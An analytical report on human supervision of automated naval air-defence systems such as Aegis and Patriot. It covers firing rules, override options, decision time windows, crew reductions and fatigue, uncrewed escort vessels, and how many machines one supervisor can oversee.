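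Under weapons hold, an automatic firing rule has to be justifiable as self-defence. A rule limited to objects about to hit the ship is easier to justify than one covering every fast track within 80 miles. The software may accept both rules, so someone on board has to check the settings against the order, and again whenever the order changes.

### An illustration: one rule and three tracks

The following rule is invented, and so are its numbers. Real doctrine statements are secret. Suppose a destroyer expects an attack from the north, and its captain activates this statement in Auto-Special:

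*Fire at any air track that is within 15 nautical miles, lies between north-west and north-east of the ship, is below 200 feet, is faster than 450 knots, is heading to pass within one mile of the ship, and has given no valid military or civilian IFF reply.*

Three tracks then appear. One is a sea-skimming missile, which flies just above the waves to hide from radar. Another is an airliner that has just taken off. The third is a friendly jet that is returning low to avoid enemy radar and whose transponder has failed.

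| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 nautical miles | 12: met | 12: met | 11: met |
| North-west to north-east | North: met | North: met | North: met |
| Below 200 feet | 30: met | 14,000: not met | 150: met |
| Faster than 450 knots | 560: met | 350: not met | 480: met |
| Heading for the ship | Yes: met | Yes: met | Yes: met |
| No valid IFF reply | None: met | Civilian code: not met | None: met |
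| Result | Ship fires | Ship does not fire | Ship fires |

The rule handles the missile as the captain intended. At 560 knots, the missile needs about 77 seconds to cover 12 miles. If the crew took 50 of those seconds to prepare a manual shot, the interceptor would have only about 27 seconds to reach the missile, and there would probably be no time for a second attempt.

The airliner's transponder, height and speed each keep it outside the rule, so it would be safe even if the transponder failed. The jet is flying like a missile, so only an IFF reply could have distinguished it from one, and that reply is missing. The computer is about to kill a friendly pilot even though it has applied the rule correctly.

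The captain could have written the rule differently. Lowering the height limit to 100 feet would spare this jet, but the system would not fire at a missile flying at 120 feet. Excluding a corridor for returning aircraft would protect pilots who kept to it, but would also let through a missile in that corridor. Another condition could exempt tracks that the crew has marked as friendly, which would spare the jet if Red Crown knew about the broken transponder and someone had marked the track in time.

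The captain could instead keep the conditions and change the setting to Auto SM. The computer would then prepare the shot and wait for the crew. At 480 knots, the jet is about 80 seconds away, which is long enough for somebody to ask Red Crown whether a friendly aircraft is due from the north. But the computer would also wait before firing at every real missile, and if four arrived together, the crew might not have time to ask about each one.

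Whether the jet is a permitted target would also depend on the weapons control status. Under weapons free, it is permitted because nobody has identified it as friendly. Under weapons tight, the captain would have to decide beforehand whether "low, fast, silent and coming from the north" is enough to identify a target as hostile. With Auto-Special active, the captain has in effect already decided that it is, for every track that fits the description.

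### Phalanx and Patriot

The choice is simpler for a Phalanx crew, which mainly decides when to allow automatic fire. The gun's modes run from fully automatic to manual aiming and firing, and the missile systems supervisor operates the gun from the combat information centre. Because Phalanx defends only the last mile or so around the ship, a badly timed setting is most dangerous to whatever is nearby. A crew that expects its own helicopter back has good reason to take the gun out of automatic first.

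Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement. Operators can identify each track themselves or let the system label it, and they can choose semi-automatic or automatic engagement. If both settings are automatic, nobody has to judge the target. If only identification is automatic, the crew approves shots at targets that the software has identified.

Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he reports that an engineer at the manufacturer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft of every kind, so its software has more chances to misidentify what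 it detects.

Hawley complained mainly that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Once a crew selects it, operators have few chances to influence how the system chooses and engages targets. An Aegis captain who worries about friendly jets can rewrite one condition and leave the rest alone. In 2003, a Patriot officer with the same worry could only leave automatic mode or keep the launchers from firing.

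Army commanders tried the second option during the invasion of Iraq. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This resembles the Aegis key at red and has the same weakness. If the system has already selected a track to engage, making a launcher ready makes it fire, but an officer who has forgotten that the battery is in automatic mode may think this only prepares it to fire. One of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with this misunderstanding.

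The Air Force, which already had operational control of Patriot units, then barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even to defend themselves. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. They protect friendly aircraft, but he warned that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask for permission.

### The Navy's habits and the Army's

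Kahn and colleagues compared the two services to show that organizations can use similar automation in very different ways. They found that the Aegis doctrines closely match the Patriot modes. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, prepare a shot for a person to fire, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them.

In this account, the Army relied more on the machine than the Navy did. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot air defence system, on the grounds that crews had very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Crews trained through rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to fire early and not question the system. In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, and they could do so manually even when the system was in an automatic mode. Navy training material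 included warnings that equipment fails and placed responsibility on the sailors on watch.

One piece of this evidence, a 1991 Navy training manual, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. That advice fits the scepticism that Kahn and colleagues credited to the Navy. But the manual also said that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A person following that instruction would fire on the jet in the illustration, just as the system would under its automatic rule.

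The comparison also makes the two systems seem more alike than they were. According to Scharre, Aegis crews wrote their own rules, while Patriot crews in 2003 chose from a handful of modes that others had designed years earlier. A crew that has argued over a rule for months probably knows its weak points better than one that received it with the equipment. The Navy's apparent caution may come partly from this difference in design and partly from the Army's greater concern with ballistic missiles. Hawley thought defending against these missiles was too fast and complex for a person to approve each step.

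Patriot could already fire by itself when the Army fielded it in the 1980s, but the Army told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. According to Hawley, that changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army was pleased with the system's performance against Iraqi missiles and grew more confident in it.

Scharre also contrasted the experience of the people in charge. Galluch had 18 years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he commanded one, whereas the officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training. This comparison somewhat favours the Navy, because a captain can't be in the combat information centre all day and night. It would be fairer to compare the lieutenant with the tactical action officer who holds the captain's written permission when the captain isn't there.

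## When should the crew intervene, and what can an override still stop?

While the captain of an Aegis ship sleeps, the tactical action officer runs the watch under a practice called command by negation. A senior officer delegates part of the fighting to a subordinate, who acts without asking for approval each time. The senior officer follows events and steps in only to forbid or change something. *JP 3-32* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for maritime operations, requires the subordinate to act "without delay" and keep the superior informed.

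That doctrine is mainly about groups of ships. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, describes the same practice inside a single ship and dates it to the 1940s and 1950s. Radar supplied more information than a captain could take in on the bridge, and aircraft and guided missiles left less time to use it. No captain could stay available and informed 24 hours a day, so captains began to let warfare officers decide when to fire. If an officer announces an intention in the captain's presence and the captain does not object, the officer may assume approval.

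The article extends the idea to software. The Aegis system on Australia's destroyers can fire as programmed unless a person watching it intervenes. But a warfare officer has trained with the captain, understands what the captain wants and can answer questions, whereas a doctrine statement contains the captain's conditions without the reasons for them. If an aircraft meets those conditions in a way the captain never imagined, the software fires where a good officer may hesitate.

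Command by veto also has limits, which people easily forget when they apply it to machines. According to the article, it is mostly for defensive or routine actions, because offensive actions are rarely as urgent. Australian captains never delegate the launch of a Tomahawk cruise missile to a warfare officer.

### Who may stop a shot

The tactical action officer on an American warship usually has authority to release weapons, according to *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy training text. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide, advises captains to decide how much latitude to give that officer. An officer with wide latitude can fire or stop a shot without waking the captain.

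Army air defence has a longer chain of command, and the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020) describes three ways to control engagements within it. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. Under decentralized control, the headquarters watches and intervenes only when it sees a problem. A battery that has lost all contact with its headquarters operates autonomously, which here means its human commander decides alone, under the existing rules of engagement and the last orders received.

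Under decentralized control, a battery in automatic mode has two layers of supervision by exception, because the crew can stop the machine and headquarters can stop the crew. Either can catch a mistake, but each may also assume that the other is checking.

### Why stopping a shot can be the mistake

Doctrine treats stopping a shot as risky, even when an officer is in doubt about the target. According to the Army manual, commanders at every level "must take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces" against air or missile attack. Its reasons for controlling fire closely include both the risk of hitting friendly forces and the "potentially catastrophic consequences of failed engagements". The commander of a battery that is out of contact answers for "actions or inactions". In the Australian article, too, the navy expects the warfare officer to use force in self-defence and inform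 the captain afterwards.

None of this amounts to a ruling that the two errors are equally bad. It does make the officer responsible for both, and on a ship the reason is plain: if the crew wrongly spares a missile, it may kill them and leave the ships they were protecting exposed. A supervisor who vetoes every doubtful shot is therefore gambling with other people's lives, just as one who vetoes nothing is. (The law of war adds a separate duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be protected.)

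The evidence often doesn't show which error is more likely. The Army manual's examples of grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile include appearing to be in an attack posture and giving no friendly identification code. The friendly jet in the earlier illustration, returning low and fast with a broken transponder, would meet both. An officer who suspected the jet was friendly would need more information before the missile left the launcher.

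A crew risks much less by stopping when a ship's guns support troops ashore. Anyone who sees danger may call "check firing", and the person who called it must cancel it before the guns resume, according to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page from a simulation software manual. The page is weak evidence of official procedure, but the rule makes sense because a target ashore will usually still be there a minute later.

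### What each override stops

A crew can intervene at several points, and later interventions stop less.

| Action | What it stops | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Change or switch off a doctrine statement | Later automatic shots under that rule | Shots under another rule that fits the same track |
| Leave automatic mode | Later launches without a person's approval | Missiles already in flight, or a shot that an operator wrongly approves |
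| Turn the Aegis firing key to red | Any launch, under any rule or mode | Missiles already in flight |
| Put one track on hold | Automatic engagement of that track | Missiles already in flight, or shots at other tracks |
| Break off the engagement | Further shots at that target | Missiles already in flight |
| Destroy or divert the missile | The interception, if the missile's design allows it | A missile without such a control, or one about to hit |

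The first three also stop shots that the crew wants. Rewriting a rule is the most precise of them, but it requires foresight. According to a Navy training text hosted by Integrated Publishing, Aegis operators use doctrine statements to control the radar and weapons programs as well as Command and Decision. An officer who wants to protect one aircraft has to work out which statement would cause the system to fire at it, and has to do so before an engagement, when there is time to think.

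The firing key is cruder and faster. A Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, similarly separates automatic decisions from the physical ability to fire. In this posture, the firing devices are installed and the system may be set to engage automatically, but according to the slide's notes, nothing can fire until operators take further steps.

Patriot crews can order an "engage hold" on a single track, which prevents the system from engaging that track automatically while automatic mode continues for everything else. According to the Army manual, the order's main purpose is to avoid wasting missiles by keeping the system from starting a second engagement before the first has finished. A crew could also use it to spare an aircraft, but only if someone doubted the track before the launch.

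The names of the later orders are misleading if read in their everyday sense. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target, but missiles already in flight continue towards it. Commanders normally use it to keep two units from attacking the same track. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires the crew to prevent missiles in flight from hitting the target "if technically possible". An officer who realizes just after launch that the target is a friendly aircraft needs "hold fire", because "cease fire" would not stop the missile.

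Whether a crew can stop a missile in flight depends on the missile's design. Some missiles home on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target, so switching off the beam may make them miss. If a missile has its own radar, the crew may have to command it to destroy itself or turn away. If the ship fired at the friendly jet from the illustration at 11 nautical miles, an interceptor averaging 800 metres per second would reach it in about 19 seconds. In that time, someone would have to discover the mistake and give the order, and an operator would have to carry it out.

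Overriding a gun system such as Phalanx stops it from firing more rounds, but those already in the air continue towards the target or whatever lies behind it.

### How many seconds the crew has

The veto window runs from when a supervisor can first know what the system is set to do until the last moment an override still works. Its upper limit depends on distance and speed. The example below illustrates this with assumed figures, which do not describe any real ship or missile.

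Suppose a ship's radar antenna is 20 metres above the sea and an attacking missile flies at 5 metres. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it crosses the radar horizon. As an approximation, that distance in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, or about 27.6 km here. Suppose also that the system needs 8 seconds to form a track, that the ship's interceptor averages 800 metres per second, and that the crew wants to destroy the missile no closer than 5 km away. Then:

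*Time to decide = (detection distance − intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − time to form a track − interceptor's flight time*

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little slower than sound, takes about 75 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km mark. Forming the track takes 8 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes about 6, which leaves the crew about 61 seconds. A missile flying at 850 metres per second covers the same distance in less than 27 seconds, which leaves the crew about 12.

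In 61 seconds, an officer can ask another operator about the track and perhaps hear the answer to a radio call. The manual shot that Captain Galluch's team demonstrated in the Aegis simulator took well under a minute, so it might just fit in that time. In 12 seconds, the officer can read the screen and react but has hardly any time to find out anything the screen doesn't show.

Changing the assumptions shortens the time further:

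| Situation | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, one shot | 61 s | 12 s |
| Time kept for a second shot after a miss | 48 s | None |
| Four missiles together, one shot at each | 15 s per missile | 3 s per missile |
| Radar detects the missile at half the distance | 15 s | None |

The second row assumes that the crew needs 3 seconds to see that the first shot has missed, and that the second shot must still hit at 5 km. Against the fast missile, the ship would have to fire its first shot about 7 seconds before the system had formed a track. The crew could instead launch two interceptors together, which would preserve the 12 seconds but use up interceptors faster.

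The third row assumes that one officer considers the missiles one at a time, and that the ship can fire at all of them and guide every interceptor at once. If the ship can't, the officer has less time.

The time a crew has to decide whether to intervene depends on the weather as well as the enemy. CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs, reproduces a chart of the distances at which the main Aegis radar began tracking targets in 20 Navy live-fire exercises. Conditions in the air and sea changed the distance by a factor of up to three or four. A crew that practised in good conditions could lose most of its decision time in bad ones.

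Even these figures overstate how long a crew has to veto an automatic launch, because they measure the time until the last useful launch, and an automatic mode can fire sooner. In the simulator demonstration, Auto-Special launched within a few seconds, so the crew could have only that long to object, even against the slow missile. A designer could add a delay for the crew to object, but the ship might need that time for a second shot.

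Detecting the missile earlier is a better way to gain time. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could have a line of sight to the missile at about 235 km. If the aircraft were near the ship and could distinguish the missile from the waves at that distance, the crew would have about 13 minutes before the slow missile arrived and between four and five minutes before the fast one did.

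### When the supervisor is not aboard

A supervisor on another ship or ashore has less time to intervene because the communications link adds a delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach its destination through a high-orbit satellite, and relays, encryption and processing add to that. If the total delay were 2 seconds in each direction, the 12 seconds in the example would shrink to 8, and the supervisor would be seeing a picture 2 seconds old.

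The Australian article reports that in ballistic missile defence, shore headquarters tell a ship where to look but do not control the engagement, because communications are too slow for them to conduct it accurately. The veto stays with the commander at sea. This is stronger evidence against guiding an interceptor from ashore than against vetoing one. Guidance needs a stream of precise updates, while a veto is a single message and can tolerate more delay if the missile is slow or the warning comes early.

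Jamming is a more serious problem because, under command by negation, the system proceeds unless the supervisor objects. A vessel in automatic mode receives no objection whether its supervisor approves or the link is jammed.

Designers can reverse this by letting the vessel fire only while it keeps receiving a signal from its supervisor. An enemy could then disarm the vessel by jamming the signal before attacking. No setting avoids both dangers, and designers have had less guidance on which to accept since the Pentagon dropped its explicit rule on lost communications in 2023. They can make jamming harder by providing several links. The Army manual recommends a primary method and three fallbacks for communications between headquarters and units, and warns that the alternate or contingency method must not depend on the primary one.

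The controlling ship may also sink. The US Navy now has to plan for this at sea because, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026), the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts have deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. The Navy has not disclosed which vessel it is or what it carries. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, asked listeners to imagine "having more guns out there".

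When a Patriot battery loses its headquarters, a commander on the spot takes over. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to do this, so a navy has to decide beforehand which ship will take control, how the vessel will recognize that ship's orders, and when the handover should happen. The timing is difficult because warships often stop transmitting in order to hide, and the vessel can't distinguish a hiding ship from a sunken one.

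### Orders for a vessel out of contact

If nobody can reach the vessel, the only human control left is the orders people gave it before they lost contact. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) proposes a way to write such orders. A commander states the mission in a form that both people and computers can read. Software checks the orders for contradictions, and the team runs them in simulation and revises them until they work. Digital signatures and encryption protect the messages and make it hard for an enemy to forge an order, but they can't get a message through jamming.

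A summary of the same project, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, states the aim as confidence that vessels "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what is forbidden.

The researchers worked through four missions of increasing difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates from seizing a merchant ship, and responding when a hospital ship appears to transmit a warship's radar signals, which an adversary has planted. In one version of the last mission, the uncrewed system immediately sends a swarm of robots and attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which the researchers call a war crime. In the other, the constraints in its orders prevent the automatic counterattack.

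Brutzman and colleagues tested the method in constructed scenarios, with funding from the missile maker Raytheon, where one of them worked. This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that people can keep control over long distances and periods, even when an enemy disrupts communications. Checking orders for contradictions can reveal conflicting instructions, but not fake signals from a hospital ship. For missions of this kind, the researchers required a person to confirm the identification and authorize lethal force, so a vessel cannot fire while it is out of contact, even at a real attacker.

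For an uncrewed vessel, that may be acceptable. The argument for treating a missed shot as seriously as a mistaken one depends on the lives aboard the ship under attack, and this vessel has no crew. If it wrongly holds its fire, the navy loses only equipment, unless the vessel was protecting a crewed ship. Firing on a hospital ship by mistake may kill patients.

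## How small have the crews become, and what work is left to them?

Navies cut crews mainly to save money. The crew is the largest single expense over a warship's life, according to *Military Personnel* (2003), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO). Running a ship accounts for about 65 percent of its lifetime cost, and people account for roughly half of that.

The US Navy planned for its next destroyer, then called DD(X) and later the Zumwalt class, to have a crew 60 to 70 percent smaller than that of the existing Arleigh Burke class. GAO estimated that this could save about $18 billion over the lives of 32 ships.

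The Navy also wanted a small crew for the Littoral Combat Ship, a lighter vessel for coastal waters. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010) gives the total as 78 people, made up of a core crew of 40 to run the ship, 23 for its aircraft and typically 15 for whatever mission equipment it carried. Three years later the Navy was testing a core crew of 50 and planning to fit the ships for up to 98 people in all, according to an official report quoted in *LCS Manning Lessons for the OPC* (2013), a post on Chuck Hill's CG Blog.

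| Ship | Date | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arleigh Burke destroyer | 2003 | More than 350 | GAO |
| Zumwalt destroyer, as planned | 2003 | 125 to 175 | GAO |
| Littoral Combat Ship, as planned | 2010 | 78 | GAO |
| Littoral Combat Ship, as revised | 2013 | Room for up to 98 | Chuck Hill's CG Blog |

The Zumwalt figure was a goal, and the Navy was already thinking of relaxing it in 2003.

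### The crew and the watch

These totals include cooks, mechanics and people who are asleep. The number of watchstations, the positions that someone fills while the ship is under way, is a better measure of how many sailors run and fight a ship at a given moment. GAO listed 61 on an Arleigh Burke. Sailors stand watch in three shifts, and some positions are not always filled, so the 61 stations required 163 people, less than half the crew. The planned Zumwalt had 20 stations and needed 60 people.

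On GAO's list, 21 of the Arleigh Burke's 61 stations were on the bridge or in engineering, and the other 40 covered combat, communications, intelligence and repairs to the combat equipment. The designers hoped to cut the 21 to 4 and the 40 to 16, a proportionally larger cut in running the ship than in fighting it. Merchant shipping had already shown that a ship could be run with fewer people. A Navy bridge watch took about 11, whereas a commercial ship managed with one on watch and another on standby.

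The Zumwalt's designers planned to staff the combat information centre with fewer people by merging jobs. On older ships, each station had its own display and database, and a sailor trained for one could not easily help at another. The designers planned to train sailors in several kinds of warfare and use one console for the work of several. They also included a spare station for periods of heavy work.

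| Arleigh Burke stations | Planned Zumwalt station |
|---|---|
| Tactical action officer | Tactical action officer |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator, missile system supervisor, radar system controller | One air-defence operator |
| Identification supervisor, electronic warfare supervisor, decoy operator, damage control console operator | One information operator |
| Combat systems coordinator, fire control supervisor, three repairers and three others | One command centre officer |

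The second row matters most for supervision. On the older cruisers described earlier, one person operated the main radar, another coordinated air defence, and a third fired the missiles. Under the Zumwalt plan, one operator would do all three jobs. This would save the time the three spent talking to each other, but it would leave two fewer people to notice if a track looked wrong. The tactical action officer could still object, and so could the information operator, who would take over the identification supervisor's work.

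These were the designers' working estimates. Officials told GAO that the old and new jobs did not match neatly and that the numbers would change.

Engineers at two Navy research centres tried a similar exercise for submarines in their master's project, *Submarine Combat Systems Engineering Project Capstone Project* (Becker, Cookinham and colleagues, 2011). They modelled a more automated combat control system for the Virginia class and concluded that it could cut the number of people needed from 48 to 23, with four operators on each shift who would be busy 34.1 percent of the time on average. They also expected a better-rested crew and savings of $41.7 million a year.

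But an average load of about a third is a poor guide to the load during the few minutes when everything happens at once. The model also assumed that commanders with the correct picture would make the correct decision. That may be a fair simplification for estimating workload, but it leaves out cases where the picture is wrong and somebody has to notice.

### What happened when the Navy cut crews

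In 2001 the Navy began cutting crews on its existing ships under an initiative called optimal manning. GAO found that by 2009, crews on cruisers and destroyers had shrunk by about 16 percent. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the cuts had harmed its ships' readiness and started to put sailors back.

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that the Navy spent less on personnel for most types of ship after reducing crews, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings, and the repair backlog grew. Navy officials blamed smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors. GAO did not separate these causes, so its figures don't show how much of the extra maintenance was due to smaller crews.

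The Littoral Combat Ship was designed for a small crew from the start. In 2013 the Navy sent the first one, USS *Freedom*, to Singapore to test the ship's new ways of operating, including the minimal crew, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). Breaking Defense, which obtained GAO's study before publication, reported that sailors averaged about six hours of sleep a day, a quarter less than the Navy's standard, and that engineers got even less, as quoted by the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014). Sailors slept this little even though the ship had a core crew of 50 instead of 40 and contractors did much of the upkeep.

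Part of the trouble was that some of the automation meant to save work on *Freedom* did not perform as expected, though the Navy fixed part of it on later ships, according to MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*. A small crew has few spare people to take over the work when automation falls short.

Sailors on ships with larger crews were tired too. In 2017 the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Investigators named fatigue as a contributing cause of both accidents. GAO later surveyed officers who had recently led bridge or engineering watches at sea or had charge of the combat systems as tactical action officers. Its report, *Navy Readiness* (2021), estimates that 67 percent slept five hours or less a day on their latest deployment and only 14 percent slept seven or more.

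Of 143 officers, about 65 percent sometimes or often had trouble staying alert and focused, and about 40 percent noticed slower reactions. These figures combine all three jobs, but they matter for combat supervision because they include the officer who controls the firing key on an Aegis ship. In the earlier example of a fast missile, the crew had about 12 seconds to decide, so a slow reaction would use up a large part of the time for a veto.

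The survey did not compare large crews with small ones, but it suggests how they might differ. Sailors who watch consoles also do maintenance, training and paperwork, and about 61 percent of the officers said that a shortage of sailors moderately or greatly hindered efforts to manage fatigue. Cutting the sailors who do the ship's other work can therefore weaken the combat watch, even if the watch itself loses no one.

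GAO found in *Navy Readiness* (2024) that the Navy's data on crew numbers and skills were not reliable enough. One reason, according to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*, was that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling posts meant for senior ones. If a junior sailor fills a senior post at a combat console, the watch has the right number of people but less of the experience needed to question the software. The finding covers ships' crews in general, not combat consoles specifically.

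The evidence on maintenance is less relevant, because rust and repair bills have little to do with whether an officer can stop a shot. A faulty radar, display or communications link can affect the officer's ability to do so. The Zumwalt plan removed the repairers who stood by for radars and displays, because planners expected equipment to fail less often and the crew to replace broken parts instead of repairing them. The collisions show that exhausted people on watch can miss an approaching ship. That is a reason to worry that they could also miss an approaching missile, but the collisions did not test supervision of weapons, which involves different tasks and displays.

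After recalculating the workload, the Navy raised the required crew of an Arleigh Burke destroyer by 32, or about 10 percent. That implies a total of around 350, close to the 2003 figure. The Navy told Military Times that by 2023, surface ships had 14 more sailors on average than in the summer of 2017 (*Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep*, 2023).

Crew requirements rose faster than the number of sailors. According to GAO's 2021 report, the average shortfall in enlisted crew almost doubled, from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020. By late 2023 the Navy lacked nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors for its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines, according to Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024). A ship may therefore have a small crew because its designers automated the work, or because the Navy could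 not fill posts whose work still has to be done.

### A warship with a crew of 15

The most radical American proposal for a small crew would staff a ship almost entirely with weapons and tactics specialists. *Analysis of a Lightly Manned Autonomous Combat Capability (LMAAC) Concept* (Gallup and Trask, 2019) describes a ship of about 1,000 tons and less than 200 feet, a concept developed at the Naval Postgraduate School. Machines would steer it, avoid other traffic and look after its engines. The crew of 15, under a lieutenant or lieutenant commander, would oversee the automation, provide security and handle combat.

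The crewed ship would mainly fire long-range missiles at ships and targets ashore in the western Pacific. It would operate in packs of four or five with six Sea Hunters, uncrewed vessels that would serve as sensors. Gallup and Trask claimed that 15 of the crewed ships and 18 Sea Hunters would together cost less than one destroyer. Their estimate deserves some caution because it was sponsor-funded and nobody had built the ship.

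Gallup and Trask presented the ship as an intermediate step between today's warships and uncrewed armed vessels. The Navy, they wrote, had spent years discussing what Sea Hunter might do without settling on a mission. People distrusted an autonomous ship, reacted badly to the idea of arming one, and worried about how to secure and command it. They argued that a small crew would avoid these objections because someone aboard would control the missiles. The Navy could add more automation as exercises gave it reason to trust the system. They thought that fully uncrewed combat vessels were a long way off and that the human brain was still the best available instrument for perception and intuition.

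Their case is strongest on communications. Jamming can cut off a remote supervisor, but a crew aboard can approve or forbid a shot even when every link is down. The ship's main mission is to attack distant ships, which rarely has to happen within seconds, so there is usually time for human approval.

Defending the ship itself is harder. Gallup and Trask expected that larger warships in the same waters would not survive the first exchange of missiles, and they proposed sending 15 people there. With people aboard, wrongly holding fire can kill them as well as destroy equipment, so the commander has a much stronger reason to switch on automatic defence. That mode leaves the least time for the human judgment a crew brings.

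If a crew of 15 worked in three shifts, as on a destroyer, five people would be on watch, compared with the 20 stations planned for the Zumwalt. They would have no bridge or engine room to run as long as the automation worked. Gallup and Trask themselves described such automation as in its infancy, and said that most of the remaining development concerned avoiding traffic in shipping lanes. If it failed halfway through the planned 60 days at sea, weapons specialists would have to navigate and make repairs, and they would lose sleep to the extra work, as *Freedom*'s crew did.

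### Crewed ships with uncrewed escorts

The uncrewed vessel that deployed with the *Theodore Roosevelt* in autumn 2026 is a Seahawk, a 42-metre successor to Sea Hunter that displaces 145 tons, according to an unnamed source in *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Its maker, Leidos, said personnel from the carrier had operated a Seahawk during an exercise near Hawaii earlier in the year.

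The acting Navy secretary's remark about "more guns" may describe an ambition more than Seahawk itself. *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and that it carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. If it is still unarmed, its supervisors have to judge what it detects and where it goes, but not whether to stop it from firing.

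Britain has similar plans. Thubron's *Crewless warship concept pushes autonomous naval warfare closer to reality* reports that the head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, expects the first uncrewed escorts to sail with British warships within two years. The shipbuilder Navantia has offered a 75-metre design with no bridge or normal crew spaces, which could carry sensors or missiles in containers. At about 1,000 tonnes, it would weigh roughly the same as Gallup and Trask's ship, but with nobody aboard instead of 15.

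Navantia has not given a price or a building schedule. Shephard reported that the Royal Navy had not yet set a requirement or timeline for another proposed uncrewed vessel, the submarine-hunting Type 92. The two-year goal is therefore better evidence of what the Royal Navy wants than of what it will have.

The US Navy cancelled its Constellation-class frigate while two ships were under construction, because the price was approaching that of a destroyer. In September 2026, Wirtz argued in *The Surface Navy in an AI World* that the replacement, known as FFX, should not try to be a cheaper destroyer. In Wirtz's view, uncrewed vessels could carry more weapons and stay at sea longer. The frigate's special contribution would be its crew, who could see a situation for themselves and exercise judgment while several uncrewed vessels supplied most of the firepower.

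Wirtz acknowledged the fear that people in this position will come to defer to the machine, and proposed designing the ship around cooperation between crew and machine. That is a sensible aim, but a basic difficulty remains. As a navy moves more firepower to the other vessels, more of the crew's judgments concern places where the crew is not present.

### Watching several ships at once

A team that supervises only its own ship has one set of firing rules, one firing key and one view of the sea. Each additional armed vessel brings another set of rules, and the team can judge the same aircraft differently under each set.

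Suppose a frigate has an armed uncrewed vessel ten miles to the north and another ten miles to the south. All three use the rule from the earlier illustration, which covers low, fast tracks that send no identification reply and are heading to pass within a mile of the vessel using it. A friendly jet with a broken transponder is returning to a carrier on a course that keeps it well clear of the frigate but takes it directly over the northern vessel. The frigate's system would ignore the jet, but the northern vessel's would fire at it. To prevent this, the team has to check the jet's route against the positions of three moving vessels.

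An officer on the frigate can stop its shot by turning the firing key. To stop the northern vessel, the same officer has to identify which vessel is about to fire and send it an order over a link that may be slow or jammed. If a display freezes, nobody can walk over and check the northern vessel's equipment.

The team also has to divide its attention, probably unevenly. When missiles approach all three vessels, the people on the frigate have an obvious reason to watch the ones coming at them. The uncrewed vessels would then get the least supervision just when they were most likely to fire. Experiments would have to establish how many such tasks one person can handle, and the number depends heavily on what the vessels do. Gallup and Trask's packs would have about one Sea Hunter for each crewed ship, used as a sensor, which would be much easier to supervise than several armed escorts.

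A navy could reduce the burden by using different settings for different vessels. The frigate might fire automatically at missiles aimed at it, while the uncrewed vessels wait for approval, which puts them at greater risk of being hit. This works if the uncrewed vessels carry sensors or attack distant targets, but less well if they are escorts that must shoot down missiles aimed at the carrier, because waiting for approval then puts the carrier's crew at risk.

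## How much can one supervisor watch, and do supervisors catch the machine's errors?

Researchers who studied people controlling several ground robots at once devised a simple formula for how far one person's attention stretches. They call the result fan-out, the number of machines or tasks one operator can handle at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones:

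*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. If an uncrewed boat can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of four other boats and return to the first just as it needs help. The fan-out, or number of boats one operator can handle, is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or 5.

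An operator with five such boats would never get a pause, because five turns of 15 seconds fill the 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four boats would keep this operator busy 80 percent of the time and three would take 60 percent, so by that standard the limit is three.

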